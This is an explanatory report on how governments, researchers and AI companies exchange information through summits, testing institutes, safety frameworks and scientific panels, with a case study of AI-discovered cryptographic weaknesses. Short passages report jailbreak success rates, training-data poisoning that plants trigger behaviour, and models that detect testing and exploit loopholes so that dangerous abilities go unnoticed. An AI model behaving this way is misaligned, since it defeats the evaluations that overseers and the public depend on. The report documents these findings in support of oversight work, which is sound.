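# How AI policymakers, academics and industry researchers exchange information: conferences, testing institutes, expert panels and scenario exercises

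## What officials, researchers and companies need to learn from one another

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, governments that oversee them and outside researchers who study the technology each have knowledge the others need. Companies know what their newest models can do, often months before the public can try them. Governments know what hostile states and criminals are attempting, and what the law permits. University scientists know how to tell a sound result from a weak one, and usually have less financial stake in the answer. Since 2023 these groups have built or adapted channels for sharing this knowledge: international summits, government institutes that test models, scientific reports written for ministers, an industry forum, expert panels that help draft rules, unofficial meetings between scientists from rival countries, written scenarios and crisis simulations.

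Much of the effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that develop them know far more about them than anyone else, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. Drug makers also know more about their products than regulators do, but a drug regulator can demand trial data before it allows a sale. In the United States, early government access to frontier models remained voluntary under the executive order of June 2, 2026. The order asks developers to give the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

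### An example from cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

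Officials sometimes have to decide whether to act on a company's claim that few people in government can check. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google) told the National Security Agency and the government's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, is in VandeHei's account the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the top models for such dangers. A public warning would tell attackers that there was something to find, but without one banks and hospitals would stay on the old encryption methods for longer. The administration asked the companies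 to pause the research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On December 2 the NSA and other agencies publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics.

Academic cryptographers could help settle how serious the danger is if they could see the work. *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (The Block, 2026) reports that Chris Peikert, a cryptographer and chief scientific officer at the blockchain firm Algorand, had called on AI companies in a November 20 op-ed to give academics access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Many failed attacks on a cipher are some evidence that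 it is strong, but only the company knows how many there were.

How much access outsiders need to check a company's claim depends on the claim. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts two results that Anthropic published in July 2026. Anyone can test the first, an attack on the proposed digital signature scheme HAWK, by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The second is a subtler speedup against AES, a widely used cipher. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but someone with years of experience in the field still has to confirm that the proven theorem is the one that matters for security. Outsiders have to rely on the company's word when it publishes neither code nor proof.

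In November Anthropic was more open about a different set of findings, four papers on lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions that underlie two US post-quantum standards. It shared the findings privately with several cryptographers before release, according to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. The papers came out on November 30, and a new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its own assessment the same day. The panel found that at the key sizes in use, the new method would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical.

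### Why each side keeps quiet

By pooling knowledge, officials and companies can make tools that neither could easily make alone. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter that blocks worrying conversations about nuclear technology on its models. The company had worked on it for about a year with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal. Anthropic had the model and the engineers, while the agency had knowledge of weapons, much of it secret.

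Still, a company that makes an alarming discovery has several reasons to say nothing. Test details can reveal trade secrets about how the model works, and a memo describing a danger can become evidence in a later lawsuit. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so lawyers worry when two companies discuss holding back a product. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, warns in its guide *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing soon loses its value once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or losing out to competitors, and that legal ambiguity makes this worse. In return for reporting, a company mostly wants to know who is attacking it, which kinds of misuse are real, and what the government will do with the report.

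Officials ask blunter questions. Hours before Anthropic released the lattice papers, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and three government bodies. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they wanted to know whether advanced models might break encryption and what resources agencies would need to protect their networks. But officials withhold information too. The White House discussed a framework for judging the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has no plan to publish the details. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, critics object that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines. The columnist replies that the framework serves mainly to give the government a head start on cyber attack and defence, which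 it would want to keep private anyway.

That defence covers real secrets but not embarrassment, and outsiders may not be able to tell which is the reason for withholding information. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by NIST, the US standards agency, and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter attributed this to a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

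Academics want access to companies' work and the freedom to publish what they find. Access often limits that freedom, because a company that shows a researcher an early draft will ask them to keep it confidential. Researchers who hope to see the next draft also have some reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

Partly kept secrets cause problems, as the lattice papers showed. Rumours spread for days before the papers were released. Charles Hoskinson, an industry figure who said he had been briefed, posted a hash, or scrambled fingerprint, of a paper's title. According to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, someone had worked out the title by the next morning. Even the launch of the review panel added to the alarm, because people took its existence as a sign of disaster. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a copy of the research, ended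 up reassuring the public that major cryptocurrencies were safe. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left that job to "random folks like me".

For ordinary meetings, the usual remedy for caution is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who took part. An official can then admit to confusion, or an engineer can criticise an employer's safety work, without being publicly named. Because the rule lets participants repeat what they hear, it doesn't protect trade secrets or classified facts. Those need a contract that limits what recipients may do, or a security clearance. Where the rule is not strict enough, Chatham House suggests going "off the record". The rule also makes it harder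 for people outside the meeting to judge what was said. They may hear that "a participant" thinks a model is dangerous but cannot find out whether that person built it, sells it or competes with it.

### Three kinds of exchange

People in the field use "reporting" and "sharing" loosely. The companies in the cryptography case "reported" weaknesses to the government, but nothing had yet gone wrong and no law had set a deadline, so in the Forum's terms they were sharing information. The table below shows the three activities the Forum separates, with illustrative examples in the last column.

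| | When | Direction | Purpose | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, usually before any harm | Several ways | Learning and prevention | Companies, researchers, governments | A developer briefs an agency on a new skill that its testers have found |
| Incident reporting | After an event, within a set time | One way, usually from company to authority | Oversight | The company, and a regulator or other official body | A developer notifies a regulator that thieves have copied a model |
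| Incident response | At once, while the event unfolds | Depends on the case | Containing the damage and recovering | The company's own teams, affected parties, sometimes agencies | Engineers shut off the stolen credentials |

The distinctions matter because a badly written rule for one activity can damage another. If speaking up in a sharing forum triggers a legal duty to report, companies will say less there. If the law defines "incident" too broadly, regulators will receive so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. A regulator with the power to demand reports may still lack the staff to act on them.

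The hard cases are near misses, events that could have caused harm but by luck did not. The Forum would leave most of these to voluntary sharing. It represents the companies that would have to file the reports, and narrow duties suit them, though it told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory reporting itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats the merits of near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as dependent on the setting.

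Three further kinds of exchange, scenarios, forecasts and tabletop exercises, deal with events that have not happened. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, not necessarily the most likely one, so that planners can test their plans against it. A forecast states how probable an event is, such as "a 20 percent chance that someone publicly breaks today's web encryption by 2030". A single forecast like this can hardly be proved wrong, but a forecaster's record can be, because about a fifth of all the events given a 20 percent chance should happen. In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers in an unfolding crisis, perhaps one in which the encryption has just failed, and find practical gaps such as missing telephone numbers.

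### When officials use advice

Officials do not always use the information they receive. The usual explanation comes from environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a 2003 paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, found that scientific work is more likely to influence action when it has credibility, relevance and legitimacy together. Credibility means that the audience finds the information scientifically sound. Relevance, or "salience" in the paper, means that it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. Legitimacy means that the audience sees the process that produced it as fair and unbiased. A later article, *Volcano alert level systems*, reports that the finding rests on more than 30 case studies, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies much the same three tests to health advice.

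An assessment can run into trouble by failing just one of these tests. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, an earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), gives the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which fell short on relevance. Its main audience was the governments that had signed the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they had little interest in the questions the assessors chose, so they largely ignored the answers. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had trouble with legitimacy instead. Its founders had worked hard on credibility, with peer review and careful vetting of participants, but delegates from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

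The qualities can also conflict. Involving officials early helps experts ask the right questions, but it can make the science look political. Each audience also judges these qualities for itself. People who cannot follow the mathematics judge credibility by who took part and which organisations stood behind the work, which is why it mattered that members of the cryptography panel served in a personal capacity. A company's private warning to the NSA about encryption is highly relevant, but the company has a product to sell, and most of the people the warning affects had no say in the discussion.

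### Four steps of evidence

Showing that an exchange improved policy requires evidence that people met, someone learned something, a decision changed, and the result was better than it would otherwise have been.

It is easy to show that people met, because meetings leave attendance lists and communiqués. In the cryptography case, the companies say that they talked to the government. It is harder to show that anyone learned something. The best way is to ask participants the same questions before and after a meeting, but organisers rarely do this, and secrecy makes it harder still for classified briefings. VandeHei reports that the news "spooked" the NSA, which suggests that somebody there learned something but doesn't show what.

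It is often easier to see that a decision changed than why. VandeHei writes that the companies' news prompted the NSA to issue its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which is fair evidence that the news affected the timing. But MeriTalk notes that a White House budget office memo of June 2026 already required agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030 or 2031, depending on the function, and set 2035 as the date for the rest. So the news seems to have sped up an existing policy rather than started a new one. Officials also sometimes cite advice to support what they had already decided, so a citation alone doesn't show that the advice influenced them.

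The last step takes longest. If faster migration works, it will prevent stolen records and forged signatures, which nobody can count directly because they won't have happened. By the time anyone can judge the results, elections, budgets and new discoveries will also have had effects. Cash and colleagues think it may take a decade or more to judge how science has influenced an issue.

A comparison case helps with all of this because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the exchange. Suppose that nine in ten agencies that sent staff to a briefing on encryption later sped up their migration, but so did eight in ten of the agencies that stayed away. The briefing could then account for the change in at most one in ten of the agencies that attended, and probably fewer, since those agencies may have been more worried to begin with. Allocating places by lottery would remove that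 last doubt, because the two groups would then differ only by chance before the briefing.

Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers can make rougher comparisons between the same agency before and after it had a channel, between countries with and without one, or between similar discoveries that went through different channels. The two cryptographic disclosures of late 2026 allow the last kind of comparison. The public got an independent judgement of the lattice papers on the day of release, whereas for the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported privately, it got the companies' assurance and the government's advice to hurry. But the private findings affected methods that protect the internet today, which is probably why the companies handled them differently. Comparing such unequal discoveries cannot show which channel served the public better.

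## The international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The most visible of these channels is a series of international summits. The United Kingdom held one at Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea in Seoul in 2024, France in Paris in 2025 and India in New Delhi in 2026. The series has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each host sets its own guest list and agenda, so the summits have varied widely in size, subject and how much officials and researchers could learn from one another.

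### Small meetings about safety

The UK government invited 27 other countries and the European Union to a summit on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site. China, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries that came. About 150 people attended, including company heads, academics and campaigners. On the first day, these groups met together in roundtables, and the governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and promised joint work on them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller meeting of leaders on the second day.

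A week before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK published a discussion paper on what frontier models could do, and two days later seven developers published their safety policies. These documents gave ministers something specific to ask about. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants pressed all frontier developers to publish more. On the second day, governments and companies agreed that companies would support independent tests of their next models and governments would build the capacity to run them. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute for this purpose, and the countries present backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

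Participants also proposed stronger measures, but nobody signed up to them. Several wanted to make voluntary commitments legally binding. Others suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before release, or that governments should test models early in training. The summary refers to speakers only as "participants", and the Chatham House Rule would also forbid naming them.

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to the testing deal had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access to models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

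South Korea and the UK organised the next summit, on May 21 and 22, 2024. They kept the Bletchley guest list and the split between a wide ministerial day and a smaller leaders' session, which met by video. The leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to a general statement on cooperation, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers went further in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, in which 27 nations promised to develop shared risk thresholds. These would be the points at which a model's abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, pose a severe risk unless the developer adds safeguards. Governments would find it hard to set such thresholds without knowing what companies measure, so the promise implied a good deal of technical exchange.

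Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Velasco and colleagues call this the first genuinely global agreement among advanced AI companies, with signatories from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China.

### Paris, New Delhi and the turn to adoption

France's summit, on February 10 and 11, 2025, shifted the focus mostly to adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. France expected more than 90 countries to attend. Far more people could contribute than at Bletchley. Working groups and open calls for ideas fed into five themes: public interest, the future of work, innovation, trust and security, and global governance. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, written by a member of the steering committee, describes a week of side events with thousands of people and hundreds of organisations.

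The organisers of the Paris summit dropped panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a session on Bengio's scientific report to a side event, according to *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), an account by the consultancy DGA Group. The US vice president, J.D. Vance, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by handwringing about safety". Fifty-eight countries signed the final statement, but the United States did not. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, the statement contained nothing concrete about AI risks, did not mention the report commissioned at Bletchley, and lacked the shared thresholds that ministers had promised nine months earlier.

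The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was larger still. Delegates from over 100 countries came, with more than 20 heads of state and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. India also opened the summit to 300,000 visitors so that ordinary people could hear leading AI thinkers. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by researchers who took part, calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The declaration dealt mainly with sharing AI's benefits, and its provisions on cooperation were voluntary and non-binding. This time the United States signed, as did China, the EU and the rest of the G7. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) counts 88 signatory countries, while Brookings counts 91 countries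 and international organisations besides the United States.

The hosts' preferences only partly explain the drift. Many governments worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Summits that invite more governments will probably discuss capacity more.

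Technical exchange continued, but with less involvement from ministers. At the New Delhi summit, Bengio presented his report, and civil society groups held sessions on how hard it is to test models that already score near the top of existing benchmarks. Some of the closed discussion took place before the summit, in October 2025, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held an invitation-only dialogue in New Delhi with two Indian think tanks. India's principal scientific adviser attended, and the Indian government gave the dialogue official pre-summit status.

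Bletchley may not have been much better on this point. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* finds a gap at every summit between the governments that make decisions and the academics and civil society groups around them, and recommends sessions where they deliberate together. Programmes and guest lists show that scientists had less time in front of ministers after Seoul, but a minister may have learned more from an engineer at a New Delhi stall than from a roundtable at Bletchley.

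### Which companies kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul company commitments are easier to follow up because each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a framework should set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company will keep risks below them. If safeguards cannot do that, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

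The commitments also let companies withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or if the details' commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. Companies should still share those details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The commitments do not name anyone to check whether companies comply.

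The count comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR has a stake in the idea, having proposed such frameworks in 2023 and helped Anthropic write the first. Four more companies signed after Seoul, bringing the total to 20. The most recent full count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), found that 12 of them had published a framework. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, on the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page, also gives 12 and describes implementation as mixed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites METR and still puts the number of signatories without a framework at eight. Those eight include all three Chinese signatories.

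METR also recorded what each framework contains. The table sorts the signatories by which of three elements from the Seoul text their frameworks contain: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The source for the companies without a framework is METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Position by METR's records | Signatories |
|---|---|
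| Framework with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework with two | Amazon and xAI (no conditions for halting development), Magic (none for halting deployment) |
| Framework with one | Naver (halting deployment), Nvidia (halting development) |
| Framework with none of the three | Cohere |
| Related documents, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
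| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 signatories published something, but only six published a framework with all three elements. Companies' enthusiasm in Seoul did not reliably predict whether they followed through. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman called the commitments "such a crucial step forward" in the UK government's announcement, but Inflection is listed among the companies without a framework.

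Not all 12 frameworks in METR's count resulted from the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months earlier. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, so later revisions may be due more to the law than to the summit. The deadline probably had the most influence on companies that had no framework before Seoul and no law requiring one, but METR's count cannot show what those companies would have done without it.

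Companies can also weaken commitments they have published. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. It cited collective action problems, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue. The change seems to fit the Seoul clause that lets companies change their approach if they explain why, but it fits poorly with the promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot contain. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step sets off an alarm.

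The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published more recent grades in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It graded the safety frameworks of nine companies, and Anthropic got the highest mark, a B-. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which signed in Seoul, got an F and a D-. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that did not sign, also got an F and a D-. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

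DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 companies that signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024, which included testing models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

### Scoring a vaguer set of promises

Counting documents is a way to check a promise to publish them. The commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 were broader, and included testing by outside attackers, information sharing and "empowering" safety teams. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the 16 signatories had kept them.

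They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, with an AI search tool to catch what they had missed. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it had kept the promise, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. They made 480 judgements across 16 companies.

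The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The average for protecting model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure.

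A company can keep a promise and still score zero on this scale if it publishes no adequate evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and some signatories mostly do not build models and so have few weights to guard. A firm that briefed an agency privately every week but published nothing about it could score zero on "information sharing with government". The scores therefore measure how far the public can check whether companies kept their promises. They also have no baseline from before 2023, so a high scorer may only have written down what it was already doing.

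Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should define exactly what counts as fulfilment, suit each signatory's business and allow public verification, for example through a report six months after signing. The Seoul commitments did better on verification because they set a publication deadline, but worse on defining fulfilment because companies could decide what a threshold was, and some frameworks contain no thresholds.

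### Permanent staff or a free hand for the host

Nobody at the summits has the job of asking the previous year's signatories what they did. Velasco and colleagues proposed a remedy in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The 30 authors came from universities, think tanks, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutions, and not all of them endorsed every recommendation. They credited the first two summits with achievements but thought these depended on hosts who knew the subject. Each new host could change the summit's focus, and the records and contacts from one summit might not reach the next.

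They proposed a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next, while the host kept control of the event. Three successive hosts would plan the agenda together. Countries would bid two years ahead to host, and the host region would rotate. Technical experts and ministers would meet between summits to review progress on earlier promises.

Their most contentious proposal was to split the summit into two tracks. One would deal only with the governance of the most advanced AI, with a core group of governments and the leading companies. The other, open to many more countries, would cover uses of AI in the public interest. The split would keep technical discussion from being crowded out, as later happened in Paris. They foresaw the charge of elitism and relied on the wider track to answer it. But the 15 countries and the EU on the suggested core list include no African or Latin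 American state, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all been at Bletchley. The early climate panel lost legitimacy among developing countries for much the same reason.

Their own memo contains much of the case for keeping the series informal. A president or prime minister who can shape a summit will put effort into it, and negotiators can use the publicity to extract promises. The Seoul summit secured its company commitments without a secretariat. A formal body would need money, a founding agreement and a host institution, and choosing the host would be difficult. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already serves as secretariat for another AI partnership, but China is not a member. A body with its own powers might also lose the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In New Delhi, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the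 United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", although his government signed a non-binding declaration.

Four summits are too few to show whether Seoul succeeded because the format was loose or because both its organisers cared about safety. But that looseness also let the next host sideline safety, and a small record-keeping team would threaten few of the advantages that its critics want to preserve. Outsiders can do some of this work. METR counts frameworks, and Partnership on AI promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) to track past and future summit commitments. Unlike a secretariat that governments and companies trusted, though, outside trackers can mostly see only what companies choose to publish.

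Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in July, under the same title. They found that the series had grown and had named hosts as far ahead as 2028, but that its rules were still informal, its agendas were still set by the host and its secretariat was still improvised. They think these features limit its lasting effect on policy. They again called for two tracks, with technical meetings alongside the main events, and a more durable secretariat. By then the UN dialogue was open to all 193 member states, which weakens the argument that the summits must include everyone. That dialogue may not be a dependable substitute, since its mandate covers only one more session and some experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted found its first discussions abstract.

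### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the federal communications office (BAKOM), gives two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who led the CERN laboratory from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate and will help shape the programme. The government expects running costs of about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors may not exert undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

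Swiss officials also want to establish "stable and effective processes" for international talks on AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). This is close to the Oxford recommendation, though it does not commit anyone to a secretariat. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, and the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in New Delhi that his country looked forward to working with it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Before the Geneva summit, a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

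## Scientific reports written for governments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Each summit's host can change the subject, but the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, has continued through every change of host. It reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well the known safeguards work. It is mainly for ministers and officials, few of whom could review the research themselves and even fewer of whom could tell a sound paper from a weak one. In 2025 the United Nations created a panel to do similar work for all 193 member states. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

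### The chair decides and the countries comment

As host of the Bletchley summit, the UK commissioned Bengio to produce the report. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The UK agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a long-term international host for the work (UK government, 2025).

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each participating country nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement, and if they fail, the chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix,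 but they cannot force the removal of text.

The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 30 writers. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts of the parts they knew about. The writers then sent a single combined draft to the country panel, to senior advisers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. These reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers took up the comments they thought appropriate.

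None of the report's writers lists an AI developer as an employer. Developers could correct mistakes about their own models, but they had no vote, and the procedure did not require them to reveal unpublished results. The report can therefore inform officials about published company findings they would otherwise miss, but it can do little to uncover what companies have not published.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for countries with very different views on regulation to take part, since they don't have to agree on what to do about the findings. It also limits what a country's participation means. The official announcement carried by PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), described the report as "backed by" over 30 countries and international organisations. But the panel gave only technical feedback,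 and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated people to the panel. The countries included China but not the United States.

### Editions and updates

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An annual report soon proved too slow. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were a recent development with uncertain implications when the first edition came out. Nine months later, millions of people were using them every day.

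The team therefore began to publish shorter Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The second, in November, covered safeguards. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. They also cited research in which as few as 250 malicious documents added to a model's training data made it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

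The second full edition came out on February 3, 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, and runs to 220 pages. To complement the new UN panel rather than duplicate it, Bengio's team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. They also added scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Organisers of crisis exercises for officials have since built on the report.

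The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This affects how far officials can trust companies' test results.

### How the UN built its panel

A UN advisory body recommended creating the UN panel in September 2024, and member states accepted the recommendation the same month. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), part of the motive was that 118 countries, by the UN's count, had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting to discuss the panel's findings.

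Governments fought over how much they should control the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have at least a limited way to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed letting governments guide the administration at all. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones.

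The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a middle way, with an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts who had no direct ties to industry or government. The panel that the General Assembly created has no such council.

The United Nations chose the UN panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026), and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They come from countries including China, the United States, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

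The UN panel's report covers many more subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including jobs, schools, farming, children's rights and languages. Its wider membership probably helped. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about insecticides. The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether time saved on single tasks will add up to economy-wide growth. The resolution bars the panel from covering military uses of AI, so the report does not discuss autonomous weapons.

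Like Bengio's other team, the panel has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it sometimes makes recommendations. Its members write that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed to persuade people. They also call for a lasting platform where frontier developers, governments and scientists can talk, and describe a UN-based one as a promising option. Both may be good ideas, but a UN-based platform would benefit the UN, which created the panel.

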